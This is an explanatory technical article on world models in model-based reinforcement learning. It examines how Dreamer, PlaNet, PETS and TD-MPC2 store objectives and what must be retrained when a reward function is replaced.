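# World models with replaceable reward functions in model-based reinforcement learning

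## What is a world model with a replaceable reward function?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called the reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict what its actions do, such as where a robot arm will end up after a motor command or what a screen will show after a button press. Researchers call this predictor a world model. What an action does is separate from how much someone values the outcome, so an agent could in principle keep its world model and replace the reward, much as a driver who knows a city can go to a new address without relearning the streets. Real agents can do this only in part, because of where they store what they have learned.

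### Dynamics and reward

The usual formalism is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in a state s and picks an action a, and the environment returns a new state s′ and a reward r. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes the whole environment with one function, p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that matters for the future.

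Summing the joint distribution p(s′, r | s, a) over the possible rewards gives the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), also known as the dynamics, and averaging over the rewards gives the expected reward r(s, a). An agent that maximises its expected total reward needs only these two functions, so the reward function can change while the dynamics stay fixed. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes the objective of a general-purpose agent in this form, with the reward function indexed by task and the dynamics indexed by environment but not by task. Zhu states the assumption this requires, which is that the task does not affect what happens next, given the action. The assumption is mild for a robot in a kitchen, but it fails when the task determines when an episode ends, because the ending of an episode is part of the dynamics.

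The remaining vocabulary concerns time. The return is the sum of future rewards, each one shrunk by a discount γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

A policy is the agent's way of behaving, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from there on, and the action value q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a. For the best possible policy the action values satisfy

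q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Reward and dynamics enter on the right as separate terms and come out on the left as one number. Nobody can tell from q = 0.9 alone whether a small reward lies close by or a large one far off.

### Learning with and without a model

A model-free agent learns a policy or a value function from experience, without simulating the future. Q-learning, the classic example, keeps a table of action values. After each step, it moves one entry towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and in its simplest form it then discards the data from that step.

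A model-based agent fits a local model with two parts, an estimate T̂ of the transitions and an estimate R̂ of the reward, in the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). It then samples from that model, which is easier than collecting the samples a model-free agent would need from the world. The pattern goes back to the Dyna architecture in Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), which applied the same learning rule alternately to real experience and to experience generated by a learned model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still presents Dyna as the template for deep-learning methods. An agent can use its model to search over action sequences each time it must act (decision-time planning) or to generate trajectories for training a policy (imagination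 training).

Writers disagree over what "world model" covers. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) applies the term to the transition and reward functions together, while Zhu applies it to almost any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports prediction or decisions. A narrow definition is more useful for discussing reward replacement. Under this definition, the world model predicts what follows from an action, and a separate component, the reward head, predicts the reward. Reward swapping means giving a trained agent a new reward function while keeping its world model. A factored agent has a world model and an objective that a developer can change independently.

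### A corridor with five cells

An agent starts in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and can step left or right. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. A run ends when the agent reaches cell 1 or cell 5, and the discount is 0.9. If the agent goes right from cell 3, it can get the reward on the second step, so that move has a value of 0.9. Going left first takes two extra steps, out to cell 2 and back, so the reward arrives on the fourth step and the move has a value of 0.9³ = 0.729. The table gives the values of all six moves, first for this reward and then for a reward of 1 on entering cell 1.

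| Move | Value with the reward in cell 5 | Value with the reward in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left from cell 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Right from cell 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Left from cell 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Right from cell 3 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Left from cell 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Right from cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose two agents, one with a model and one without, have mastered the corridor with the reward in cell 5, and the reward then moves to cell 1. The agent with a model has stored six transitions, such as "left from 3 leads to 2", and all six remain true. Given the new reward function, it works backwards from cell 1 with the equation above and arrives at the mirrored values without taking a step. The model-free agent has only the old values, in which moving right from cell 3 still has a higher value than moving left. Its table doesn't record that moving left from cell 3 leads to cell 2, so it can't compute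 the new values from what it has stored.

A Q-learning agent has to unlearn its old values by acting, and it can get stuck. Suppose each update completely overwrites the old value and the agent always takes the highest-valued move. On its first run it walks to cell 5, receives nothing, and sets the value of moving right from cell 4 to 0. After that it shuttles among cells 2, 3 and 4, following leftover values that shrink but never reach 0. The move it needs, left from cell 2, has a value of exactly 0, so only a random exploratory step gets it out.

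The comparison slightly favors the model-based agent because it was given the new reward function. If it had to discover the change itself, it too would walk to cell 5, find nothing, and need some reason to try the other end. But it does learn more from a single discovery. Sutton and Barto describe a rat in a maze with two successive turns and four goal boxes holding rewards of 4, 0, 2 and 3. An experimenter puts the rat directly into the box that used to hold 4, and the rat finds that it now holds 1. If the rat plans with a model, it changes its first turn on the next run and heads for the 3, without having walked the route to the devalued box again. A rat that relies on stored action values would have to run the maze, possibly many times, before its first turn changed.

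### Four places where an objective can lodge

Replacing the reward function is harder in modern agents than in the corridor agent, whose model is a complete and exact lookup table. Modern agents learn all their components with neural networks. Typically, an encoder compresses the agent's observations into a vector called the latent state, and the world model predicts the next latent state. From the latent state, a reward head predicts rewards, a critic estimates values, and an actor chooses actions. The old objective can shape the reward head, the actor and critic, the latent representation, and the data the agent collected. Replacing the reward head leaves the other three unchanged.

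The reward head, which maps a latent state to a predicted reward, is the obvious part to change. A developer can retrain it on newly labelled examples or replace it with a handwritten formula.

The actor is the network that chooses actions, and the critic is the network that estimates future reward. Like the value table in the corridor, both already combine reward and dynamics. Sutton's 1991 abstract, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, describes learning as a way of "compiling planning results". A compiled program does not change when someone edits its source code. Similarly, an agent such as Dreamer, whose actor learns from trajectories that the world model generates, keeps pursuing the old reward until its actor has trained again.

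Animal experiments suggest that longer training makes behaviour less responsive to a change in the value of an outcome. Sutton and Barto describe a study in which Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely and then made some of them ill with an injection. When the lever came back, those rats pressed it less from the start, although none of them had ever been sick after a press. Adams then compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Making the pellets repellent sharply reduced pressing in the first group but hardly affected the second. The usual interpretation, which Sutton and Barto note not every psychologist accepts, is that the lightly trained rats used a model of consequences and the others had formed a habit. The same test can be used on machines by changing the value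 of an outcome and checking whether behaviour changes before any new practice.

The latent representation is harder to inspect. Zhu defines a representation as control-sufficient if an agent working from it can do as well as one with the full history of observations, and warns that a representation that is easy to predict need not be useful. An encoder that maps everything to the same vector makes prediction perfect but gives the agent no basis for choosing actions. Sufficiency also depends on the reward. If a lamp in the corridor switches on and off without affecting the reward in cell 5, an encoder under pressure to be compact can drop the lamp without hurting the agent's performance. But if the next reward is for entering cell 1 only while the lamp is on, no new reward head can work, because the latent state no longer records whether the lamp is on. Bisimulation, a classical criterion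 that treats two states as one if they yield equal rewards and equivalent transitions under every action, depends on the reward in the same way. When the reward changes, the agent may need to distinguish states that the criterion merged. How much an agent loses this way depends on how its latent state was trained. Dreamer trains it partly to reconstruct the observations, including the lamp, whereas MuZero, a game-playing agent that searches with a learned model, does not.

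The data come last because they affect everything else. An agent trained with the reward in cell 5 soon stops visiting cell 1, so its model of the left end is based on a few early visits. Sutton tested a related failure in a maze where agents learned a long route to the goal over 3,000 steps, and then a shorter route became available while the old one stayed open. The standard Dyna-Q agent never found the shortcut. The shortcut wasn't in its model, and Sutton and Barto note that more planning made the agent even less likely to discover it. The maze's dynamics changed while its reward stayed the same, but a new reward can expose the same kind of gap in a model by sending the agent to places it has rarely visited. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations*, a 2023 survey, reports that planning directly in a model learned from recorded demonstrations can do arbitrarily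 worse than the best policy, because the recordings may not cover the state space.

After a developer replaces the reward function, the old one can still affect the actor and critic, the latent state, and the training data, and these take different amounts of work to fix. If the world model is sound, the actor and critic can retrain inside it without new interaction with the environment. If the latent state leaves out something the new reward depends on, such as a lamp, the developer needs to train a new encoder, which can be done on old observations if somebody kept them. If the necessary data were never collected, the agent has to act in the environment again, which is the expensive part in robotics.

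### Capability pressure

Capability pressure is selection for whatever performs best for the resources it uses. Developers apply it when they keep the design that scores higher with the same resources, and training applies it when it strengthens the internal parts that raise the score.

That definition doesn't imply that separate parts are better, and using them can reduce the experience an agent needs while increasing its computation. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) compared Q-learning and Dyna on a grid world of 3,277 states. Dyna reached an optimal policy after 62,000 steps of experience, against 531,000 for Q-learning, but it performed 3,055,000 value updates where Q-learning performed 531,000. Dyna is the better choice when experience is hard to collect, as with a robot whose joints wear out. In a fast simulator, the extra computation may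 take longer than collecting the additional experience Q-learning needs. Both agents learned with one fixed reward, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of being able to change it.

How well do separable designs compete with model-free agents on single tasks, on many tasks, and on rewards given only after training? Does their record suggest that pressure to build more capable future agents will keep the world model and the objective separate, or fuse them?

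## How does Dreamer work, and what has to be relearned when the reward changes?

Dreamer is a family of agents trained in imagination, usually with a world model learned from images. Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google, DeepMind and the University of Toronto published four versions between 2019 and 2025. The finished agent runs its actor without searching ahead, so a new reward head has no effect until the actor is retrained. How much else must be relearned depends on how much the old reward shaped the rest of the agent.

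### From search to a trained actor

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) introduced Dreamer's predecessor, PlaNet (Deep Planning Network), which learned to predict its environment in a compact latent space and used search in that space to plan its actions. PlaNet had a reward head but no actor or critic, so a new reward head would have changed its next decision.

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) kept PlaNet's world model and replaced its search with an actor and a critic. PlaNet's search counts predicted rewards only over a fixed number of steps, whereas a critic can also estimate the reward after them. On 20 simulated control tasks with image input, Dreamer averaged 823 points after five million steps, against 332 for PlaNet, and training took about 3 hours per million steps instead of 11. However, the actor and critic, like the reward predictor,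 are trained for a particular reward, so they also have to be relearned if it changes.

### The world model

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer. Its world model has six parts. At time step t, xₜ is the image or other input, aₜ is the action, rₜ is the reward, and cₜ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. A hat marks a prediction.

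- Sequence model: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Encoder: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- Dynamics predictor: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- Reward head: r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Continuation head: ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Decoder: x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The sequence model is a recurrent network, so its output at one step is part of its input at the next, and hₜ is its running summary of the past. The encoder combines hₜ with the current image to produce a probability distribution over zₜ, called the posterior because it takes the new image into account. The dynamics predictor produces another distribution over zₜ, the prior, from hₜ alone. The latent state sₜ consists of hₜ and zₜ, and both heads and the decoder take it as input. When the agent imagines, it has no image to encode, so it samples zₜ from the prior. The accuracy of imagined trajectories therefore depends on how closely the prior matches the posterior.

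All six parts train together on stored sequences of experience, and the loss at each step is L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep, where

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | sₜ) − ln p(rₜ | sₜ) − ln p(cₜ | sₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

In the last two lines, q is the posterior and p is the prior. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and sg (stop-gradient) marks a quantity that the training step treats as constant. L_dyn moves the prior towards the posterior. L_rep, with a tenth of the weight, moves the posterior towards the prior, which makes the latent states easier to predict. Latent states that contain no information would minimise both terms. To guard against this, the max(1, …) switches each term off when the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), and the decoder's term in L_pred penalises latent states from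 which the image can't be rebuilt.

The task reward enters this loss only through the term −ln p(rₜ | sₜ). The continuation term can also depend on the task, when the task decides what ends an episode. Hafner and colleagues ran into such a case when they trained DreamerV3 to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft. The environment they started from ended the episode as soon as the agent broke diamond ore, often before it had picked up the diamond, and they removed the rule. If they had kept it, the continuation head would have learned to predict that the episode ends when the agent breaks diamond ore, which would be useless for a later task such as building something out of diamonds.

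### Imagination training

Imagination training starts from latent states that the encoder computed for stored experience. From each one, the actor samples an action, the sequence model and the prior produce the next latent state, and the cycle repeats for 15 steps without generating a single image. The reward head, the continuation head and the critic then attach a reward, a continuation flag and a value v to every imagined state. From these numbers Dreamer computes a target return, working backwards from the last step. In the form used for the second version, with the continuation flag written out, the target is

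Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁],

with λ = 0.95, and at the final step the target is the critic's value. The critic learns to predict the target, and the actor learns to make actions more likely if their return exceeded the critic's estimate. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor trying alternatives.

The critic contributes more to this target than the 15 imagined steps do. DreamerV3 uses a discount of 0.997, so a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to about 333. The first 15 steps contribute less than 15 of that, and the critic supplies the remaining 95% or more. If a developer changed the reward head but kept the critic frozen, the actor would still train almost entirely towards the old objective.

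Imagined steps also take much less time than real ones. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) reports that the second version, DreamerV2, learned to play Atari video games from 468 billion imagined states, about 10,000 times the number of real inputs it received, in under ten days on one graphics processor. Its world model had about 20 million parameters, and its actor and critic had one million each. The networks that must be retrained after a reward change are therefore a small fraction of the agent, provided that the other 20 million parameters still work for the new task.

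### What changed between versions

The first version represented its latent state with Gaussian variables and handled continuous control, such as moving simulated limbs. It trained the actor by differentiating the predicted return through the world model, which works only if the reward is a differentiable function of the latent state. DreamerV2 replaced the Gaussian variables with 32 categorical variables of 32 classes each, which performed better on 42 of 55 Atari games. For Atari, it also switched to a training rule called Reinforce, which needs only the numerical return of each sampled action. DreamerV3 uses Reinforce for all tasks. This makes it easier to swap rewards, because the new reward can be any formula or program that gives a number for each imagined state.

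DreamerV2 still needed its KL loss weight set by hand for each kind of task, at 0.1 for Atari and 1.0 for continuous control. Visually rich 3D scenes contain detail that is irrelevant to control, so they call for strong pressure towards simple latent states, whereas in a game with a static background a few pixels may determine the outcome. The cut-off at 1 nat and the small weight on L_rep let DreamerV3 use one setting for both.

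The other obstacle was scale, since rewards in the control tasks lie between 0 and 1 while an Atari score can reach hundreds of thousands. DreamerV3 compresses large input vectors with the function symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), which leaves 0.01 almost unchanged and turns 10,000 into 9.2. The reward head and critic predict probabilities over a set of exponentially spaced bins, so the size of a training update doesn't depend on the size of the reward. DreamerV3 also normalises returns, shrinking large ranges to about 1 but leaving small ones alone, so that one setting of the randomness bonus suits all tasks. When Hafner and colleagues removed these techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, the KL objective mattered most, followed by return normalisation and the binned predictions. Most techniques were critical on some tasks and made no difference on others. They should also let a developer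 switch to a reward on a different scale without changing the settings.

With these changes, DreamerV3 ran on more than 150 tasks in eight domains with fixed hyperparameters, a claim repeated in the 2025 *Nature* version, *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues. Some settings did vary by benchmark, including the amount of training per step of experience and the size of the network on the control tasks. More importantly for reward swapping, each task had its own agent and world model, trained on one reward from start to finish. The results are therefore evidence of robustness, but little evidence that a world model can be reused with a different reward.

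### Giving a trained Dreamer a new reward

The design does imply a procedure for reward swapping, which follows from where the old objective sits.

1. Relabel the stored experience. DreamerV3 keeps up to five million steps, each with its old reward, and the developer replaces those rewards with the ones the new task would have given. This works only if the recordings contain what the new reward depends on.
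2. Fit the new reward head. The encoder turns the stored sequences into latent states, and the head learns to predict the new labels from them. In DreamerV3 the head is a network with a single layer, so it can succeed only if the latent state already presents the relevant information in a fairly direct form.
3. Check the continuation head, and refit it if the new task ends under different conditions.
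4. Retrain the critic and the actor in imagination, starting from the stored states.

If the rewards in the replay buffer are not relabelled, they keep pulling the critic towards the old task, because DreamerV3 trains its critic partly on stored sequences and their recorded rewards, at 0.3 times the weight of the imagined sequences. A reward head that goes on training would also drift back towards the old task. It also makes sense to start the new reward head and critic with output weights of zero, as Hafner and colleagues do at the beginning of every run. They found that randomly initialised networks could predict large rewards that didn't exist, which delayed learning.

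Retraining only the actor and critic should be practical, at least for simple tasks, because it should take less time than a full DreamerV3 run, which also trains the world model. A full run on one graphics processor took about a tenth of a day for a control task with images and up to 16 days for a game in the ProcGen benchmark.

None of these steps fills gaps in the old data. To fill them, the agent has to act in the environment again, unless it already explored before it had any reward, as the Dreamer variant Plan2Explore does.

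### How task-agnostic is the latent state?

The procedure assumes that the latent state, trained alongside the old reward head, still suits the new one. In 2019, Hafner and colleagues tested part of this assumption by training the first Dreamer's latent state in three ways. Reconstructing the image worked best on most tasks. A contrastive objective, which matched latent states to images without reconstructing them, solved about half of the tasks. Predicting rewards alone did not produce a usable latent state.

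"Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models" (2020) tests what happens when a DreamerV2 agent learns its latent state without the reward or without the images. The experiments blocked either the reward's gradients or the image's gradients (the signals that adjust the network during training) before they reached the latent state. With the reward's gradients blocked, the reward head could still learn to predict the reward from the latent state, but it could no longer influence that state.

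| DreamerV2 variant | Share of human record, capped | Median score, gamer = 1 | Mean score, gamer = 1 | Games better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.25 | 1.64 | 11.33 | – |
| Reward gradients stopped | 0.24 | 1.68 | 6.18 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
| Image gradients stopped | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

Without reward gradients, the agent lost almost nothing on the first measure, which Hafner and colleagues recommend. Its mean score fell by nearly half, but a few games in which the human gamer scored poorly dominate that average. Without image gradients, the agent performed very poorly. Hafner and colleagues repeated the experiment with DreamerV3 on 14 tasks from several domains, this time stopping the reward and value gradients together. They again found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction, though reward and value gradients helped on some tasks. The critic's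 gradients reach the latent state in DreamerV3 but not in DreamerV2, so the task influences DreamerV3's world model slightly more.

These figures are the best evidence for the claim that Dreamer's latent state is general, but they come from agents that were trained and tested on the same task. Stopping the reward gradients removes the reward from the latent state's training signal, but the reward still affects the training data, because the actor collects the images while trying to raise its score. Hafner and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a latent state learned without reward gradients might generalise better to new situations, but the experiment did not test that.

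Reconstruction also biases the latent state towards whatever fills many pixels. DreamerV2 did badly on *Video Pinball*, and *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* suggests that this may be because the ball occupies a single pixel, so preserving it does little to reduce the reconstruction loss. Learning a reward that depends on a small object can therefore fail even when no earlier reward has shaped the latent state.

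*HarmonyDream* (2023) traces the problem to the relative size of the losses. A 64 × 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers and the reward is one number, so the image loss can dominate the training of the world model. The method multiplies each loss by a learned weight that settles near the inverse of the loss's current size, so that image and reward count about equally. The survey *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024) reports that the rebalanced agent averaged 136.6% of human performance on the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows about two hours of play per game, against 112.4% for DreamerV3. The gain is smaller against the current version of DreamerV3, for which Hafner and colleagues report 125%. The method also doesn't transfer to every design. *DyMoDreamer* (2025), which adds three loss terms to DreamerV3, tested it on four Atari games and found that the learned weights matched its fixed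 weights on *Pong* but did worse on *Krull*, *Boxing* and *Road Runner*.

The rebalancing result limits what the gradient experiments can show. If the reward loss is tiny by default, stopping its gradients was bound to change little, even if reward information is useful to the latent state. Giving the reward more influence may improve scores on a single fixed task, though the evidence for the size of the gain is mixed. It also fits the latent state more closely to that reward, so the pressure to improve on one task works against reusing the model with other rewards.

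### World models without a decoder

Reconstructing every image takes a lot of computation, and researchers have tried for years to avoid it, as in *MuDreamer* (2024). Three papers from March 2026 remove reconstruction from Dreamer-style agents and train them to predict representations inside the network instead. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) replaces the decoder with a light linear layer and leaves the reward and continuation predictions unchanged. The layer maps the latent state to the embedding of the current image, which is the vector the encoder first converts the image into. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) trains a transformer to predict the embedding of the next image. Its agent improved on navigation and memory tasks in the 3D environment DeepMind Lab and matched strong baselines on the control tasks. The agent in *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) predicts a continuous internal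 representation and equalled the reconstruction-based Dreamer on Crafter, a simplified 2D game similar to Minecraft.

In these decoder-free designs, the reward head is no harder to replace than before, and the new prediction targets don't involve the reward. However, the latent state may retain different information. A decoder has to reconstruct the image, so the latent state keeps large features whether or not the current task needs them. An embedding comes from a network that is still learning, partly from the reward, and it can drop a feature without any loss term penalizing the omission. That could make a decoder-free agent worse at adapting to a new reward. It could also make the agent better when the relevant object is small, because the embedding isn't inherently biased toward things that fill many pixels. The reported scores cannot settle this, since they come from tasks the agents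 trained on.

Without a decoder, developers also lose a way to turn the vectors of an imagined trajectory back into pictures. They could use those pictures to check whether the object that a new reward depends on is still there, or even to apply an image-based reward formula.

### Dreamer 4

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, which keeps reconstruction but changes nearly everything else. Dreamer 4 never interacts with its environment during training. It learns from a fixed set of recordings of OpenAI contractors playing Minecraft for 2,541 hours, with video, mouse movements, key presses and logged game events. Recurrent networks like DreamerV3's are fast but hard to scale to such varied data, so Dreamer 4 uses two transformers instead, with two billion parameters in total. The tokenizer compresses video frames into latent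 vectors and learns by reconstructing frames with up to 90% of their patches missing. The dynamics model takes the latent vectors and actions so far and generates the next frame's latent vectors by removing noise in four passes.

Training runs in three stages.

| Stage | Networks that change | Use of rewards and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| World model pretraining | Tokenizer, then dynamics model | None |
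| Agent finetuning | Dynamics model, new policy head and reward head | Task labels and recorded rewards |
| Imagination training | Policy head and new value head | Task labels, and rewards predicted by the reward head |

The first stage needs only video and, for some of it, the matching actions. With actions for 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model still reached 85% to 100% of the accuracy gained from having all of them, depending on the measure. Contractors made the recordings before anyone chose a reward for the agent, so the data aren't biased by an actor pursuing an old objective, though they do reflect what the contractors chose to do.

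In the second stage, the developers add inputs called agent tokens to the dynamics model, each with a code for the current task, and attach two small networks to the corresponding outputs. The policy head, which serves as the actor, learns to copy the recorded human actions for that task, and the reward head learns to predict whether the task has succeeded. Agent tokens can use information from the rest of the model, but the rest of the model can't use information from them. Otherwise, it might learn that diamonds appear because the task is to find diamonds, an error Hafner and colleagues call causal confusion. They also exclude clips selected for success from the video-prediction loss, so that the model's predictions don't become over-optimistic.

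The one-way connection keeps the task out of the model's predictions while it runs, but the task still affects the model's weights, because the losses of both heads also adjust the shared transformer during finetuning. A developer who wants a world model with no trace of the 20 Minecraft tasks can use the checkpoint from the end of pretraining.

In the third stage the transformer is frozen. The policy head trains on generated trajectories, with the value head as the critic, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the policy learned by imitation. Training the whole transformer improved results slightly, but it took more compute and required extra losses to preserve the model's ability to predict. Hafner and colleagues chose the frozen version, which also separates the world model more cleanly from the policy and value heads.

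They tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each of four agents obtained each item. All four had the task code. The first three learned by imitation, the first from scratch, the second on top of Gemma 3 (a vision-language model from Google), and the third on top of Dreamer 4's world model. The fourth is the complete Dreamer 4.

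| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation on Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation on the world model | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Complete Dreamer 4 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, though it did so in only 7 of 1,000 episodes. The gains were larger for items earlier in the chain. Pretraining without rewards raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%, and imagination training raised it to 29.0%. The first comparison somewhat favors the world model, because it learned from all the recordings, while the agent trained from scratch learned only from the clips relevant to a task. Even so, a large part of the final skill came from training without rewards, as a reusable world model requires.

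A new reward could expose weaknesses in the model. Its memory covers 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes blur or change. A reward for keeping a particular set of tools over ten minutes would therefore depend on details the model predicts poorly. Hafner and colleagues say on their project page that the reward head accurately recognises success in imagined scenes, but they give no error rate there, and the claim concerns the tasks it was trained on.

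For those 20 tasks, the objective can change while the agent is running. In the diamond test, the developers gave the agent a sequence of task codes, from collecting ten logs through crafting each tool to mining diamonds, and used the same network for all of them. A task outside the list has no code, so the developers would have to find and label examples in the recordings, then repeat the finetuning and the imagination training. If the recordings contain no successes, the reward head has no examples of success to learn from, and the penalty for departing from human play keeps the policy close to what the contractors did.

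## Can the objective be changed at the moment of acting?

An agent that searches its world model before every action can respond to a new reward on its next step. It adapts fully only if the search scores plans by predicted reward alone. TD-MPC2, a planner of this type, also uses a learned estimate of the rewards beyond its planning horizon, and that estimate still reflects the old task after the reward head is replaced.

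### Searching before every action

Control engineers call the method model predictive control. The agent optimises a short sequence of actions inside its model, carries out only the first, and plans again from wherever it ends up. PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, does this in a simple form, with settings that *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* lists in full:

1. Sample 1,000 sequences of 12 actions from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
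2. Roll each sequence through the transition model from the current latent state, without generating images.
3. Score each sequence by adding up the rewards that the reward head predicts along the way.
4. Keep the best 100 sequences, fit a new Gaussian to them, and sample again, for ten rounds in all.
5. Execute the first action of the final Gaussian's mean, observe the result, and start again from step 1.

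This way of narrowing a distribution is called the cross-entropy method. PlaNet repeats each chosen action two to eight times, so its 12 planning steps cover 24 to 96 environment steps.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS a few months before PlaNet. PETS runs the same kind of search with five networks instead of one. It simulates each action sequence 20 times, drawing on different networks, and averages the reward. Where data are scarce, the networks' predictions differ, so a plan that scores well under only one network gets a mediocre average.

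PETS makes changing the objective especially easy. Its model predicts the robot's state variables directly, and its stored data contain states and actions but no rewards. The planner applies a reward formula to the predicted states, so a developer can change the robot's behaviour by editing the formula. PlaNet's predicted states are latent vectors with no readable meaning, so changing the objective requires fitting a new reward head to labelled examples.

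### TD-MPC2

PETS, like PlaNet, counts no reward beyond the end of the search. The PlaNet team suggested learning a value function to cover it, and Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, describe an agent that has one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, though it lists robustness, reliability in deployment and multitask transfer as open problems. The agent has five parts:

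- Encoder: z = h(s)
- Latent dynamics: z′ = d(z, a)
- Reward head: r̂ = R(z, a)
- Terminal value: q̂ = Q(z, a)
- Policy prior: â = p(z)

The terminal value estimates the reward that lies beyond the planning horizon. The policy prior is a small actor that suggests some of the plans. TD-MPC2 has no decoder. The first four parts train together on stored sequences, with the loss

L = Σ λᵗ ( ‖z′ₜ − sg(h(s′ₜ))‖² + CE(r̂ₜ, rₜ) + CE(q̂ₜ, qₜ) ).

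The first term compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of what actually came next. The other two are cross-entropy losses (CE) for the reward and the value, which the network predicts as probabilities over bins, as DreamerV3 does. The factor λ gives later steps less weight. The value's target is

qₜ = rₜ + γ Q̄(z′ₜ, p(z′ₜ)),

where Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of Q. The policy prior trains separately, to choose actions that Q rates highly while keeping some randomness.

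The old reward therefore affects more of TD-MPC2 than of PETS. In TD-MPC2, the reward and value losses train the encoder and the dynamics as well as their own networks, although their default weight is 0.1 and the prediction loss has a weight of 20. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) lists the size of each part of the standard 5.4-million-parameter TD-MPC2. The reward head, terminal value and policy prior account for about four fifths of the parameters. In DreamerV2 the proportions are roughly reversed.

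When TD-MPC2 acts, it looks three steps ahead and maximises

J = r̂ₜ + γ r̂ₜ₊₁ + γ² r̂ₜ₊₂ + γ³ Q(zₜ₊₃, aₜ₊₃).

The planner starts its search from the previous step's plan, shifted forward by one action. It usually runs six rounds and considers 512 action sequences in each, 24 of them from the policy prior. After each round, it moves the Gaussian it samples from towards a weighted average of the best 64 sequences.

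### The stale terminal value

TD-MPC2's terminal value, like Dreamer's critic, supplies most of the score. With a discount of 0.99 and a constant reward, the three steps that TD-MPC2 simulates account for only about 3% of it. If a developer replaces only the reward head, the other 97% still reflects the old objective.

Suppose a robot was rewarded for loading cups into a dishwasher and is now rewarded for putting cups on a shelf. Plan A puts a cup on the shelf. Plan B picks up a cup, which earns a little of the new reward, and carries it towards the dishwasher, where the robot used to earn high rewards. The terminal values below already include the discount.

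| Plan | New reward within the horizon | Terminal value from the old task | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cup to the shelf | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| B: cup to the dishwasher | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

The planner picks B, as it would for any stale value above 2.5. Planning again at the next step doesn't help, because the next search uses the same terminal value. The robot could stay near the dishwasher indefinitely, collecting nothing. Testing only the new reward head would not reveal the problem, because its predictions are accurate.

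Hansen and colleagues did not run this experiment; when they moved a trained agent to new tasks, they finetuned the whole network. The closest measurement comes from *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), in which a robot infers its reward from demonstrations, so the reward keeps changing while the robot learns. The learned policy lagged behind the best plan under the current reward, and the lag grew when the reward changed faster. Early in training, executing the planner's actions succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than executing the policy's. Once the reward settled, the policy did better than the planner. The experiment measured the lag in a policy, but a terminal value learned from the same changing rewards should lag too.

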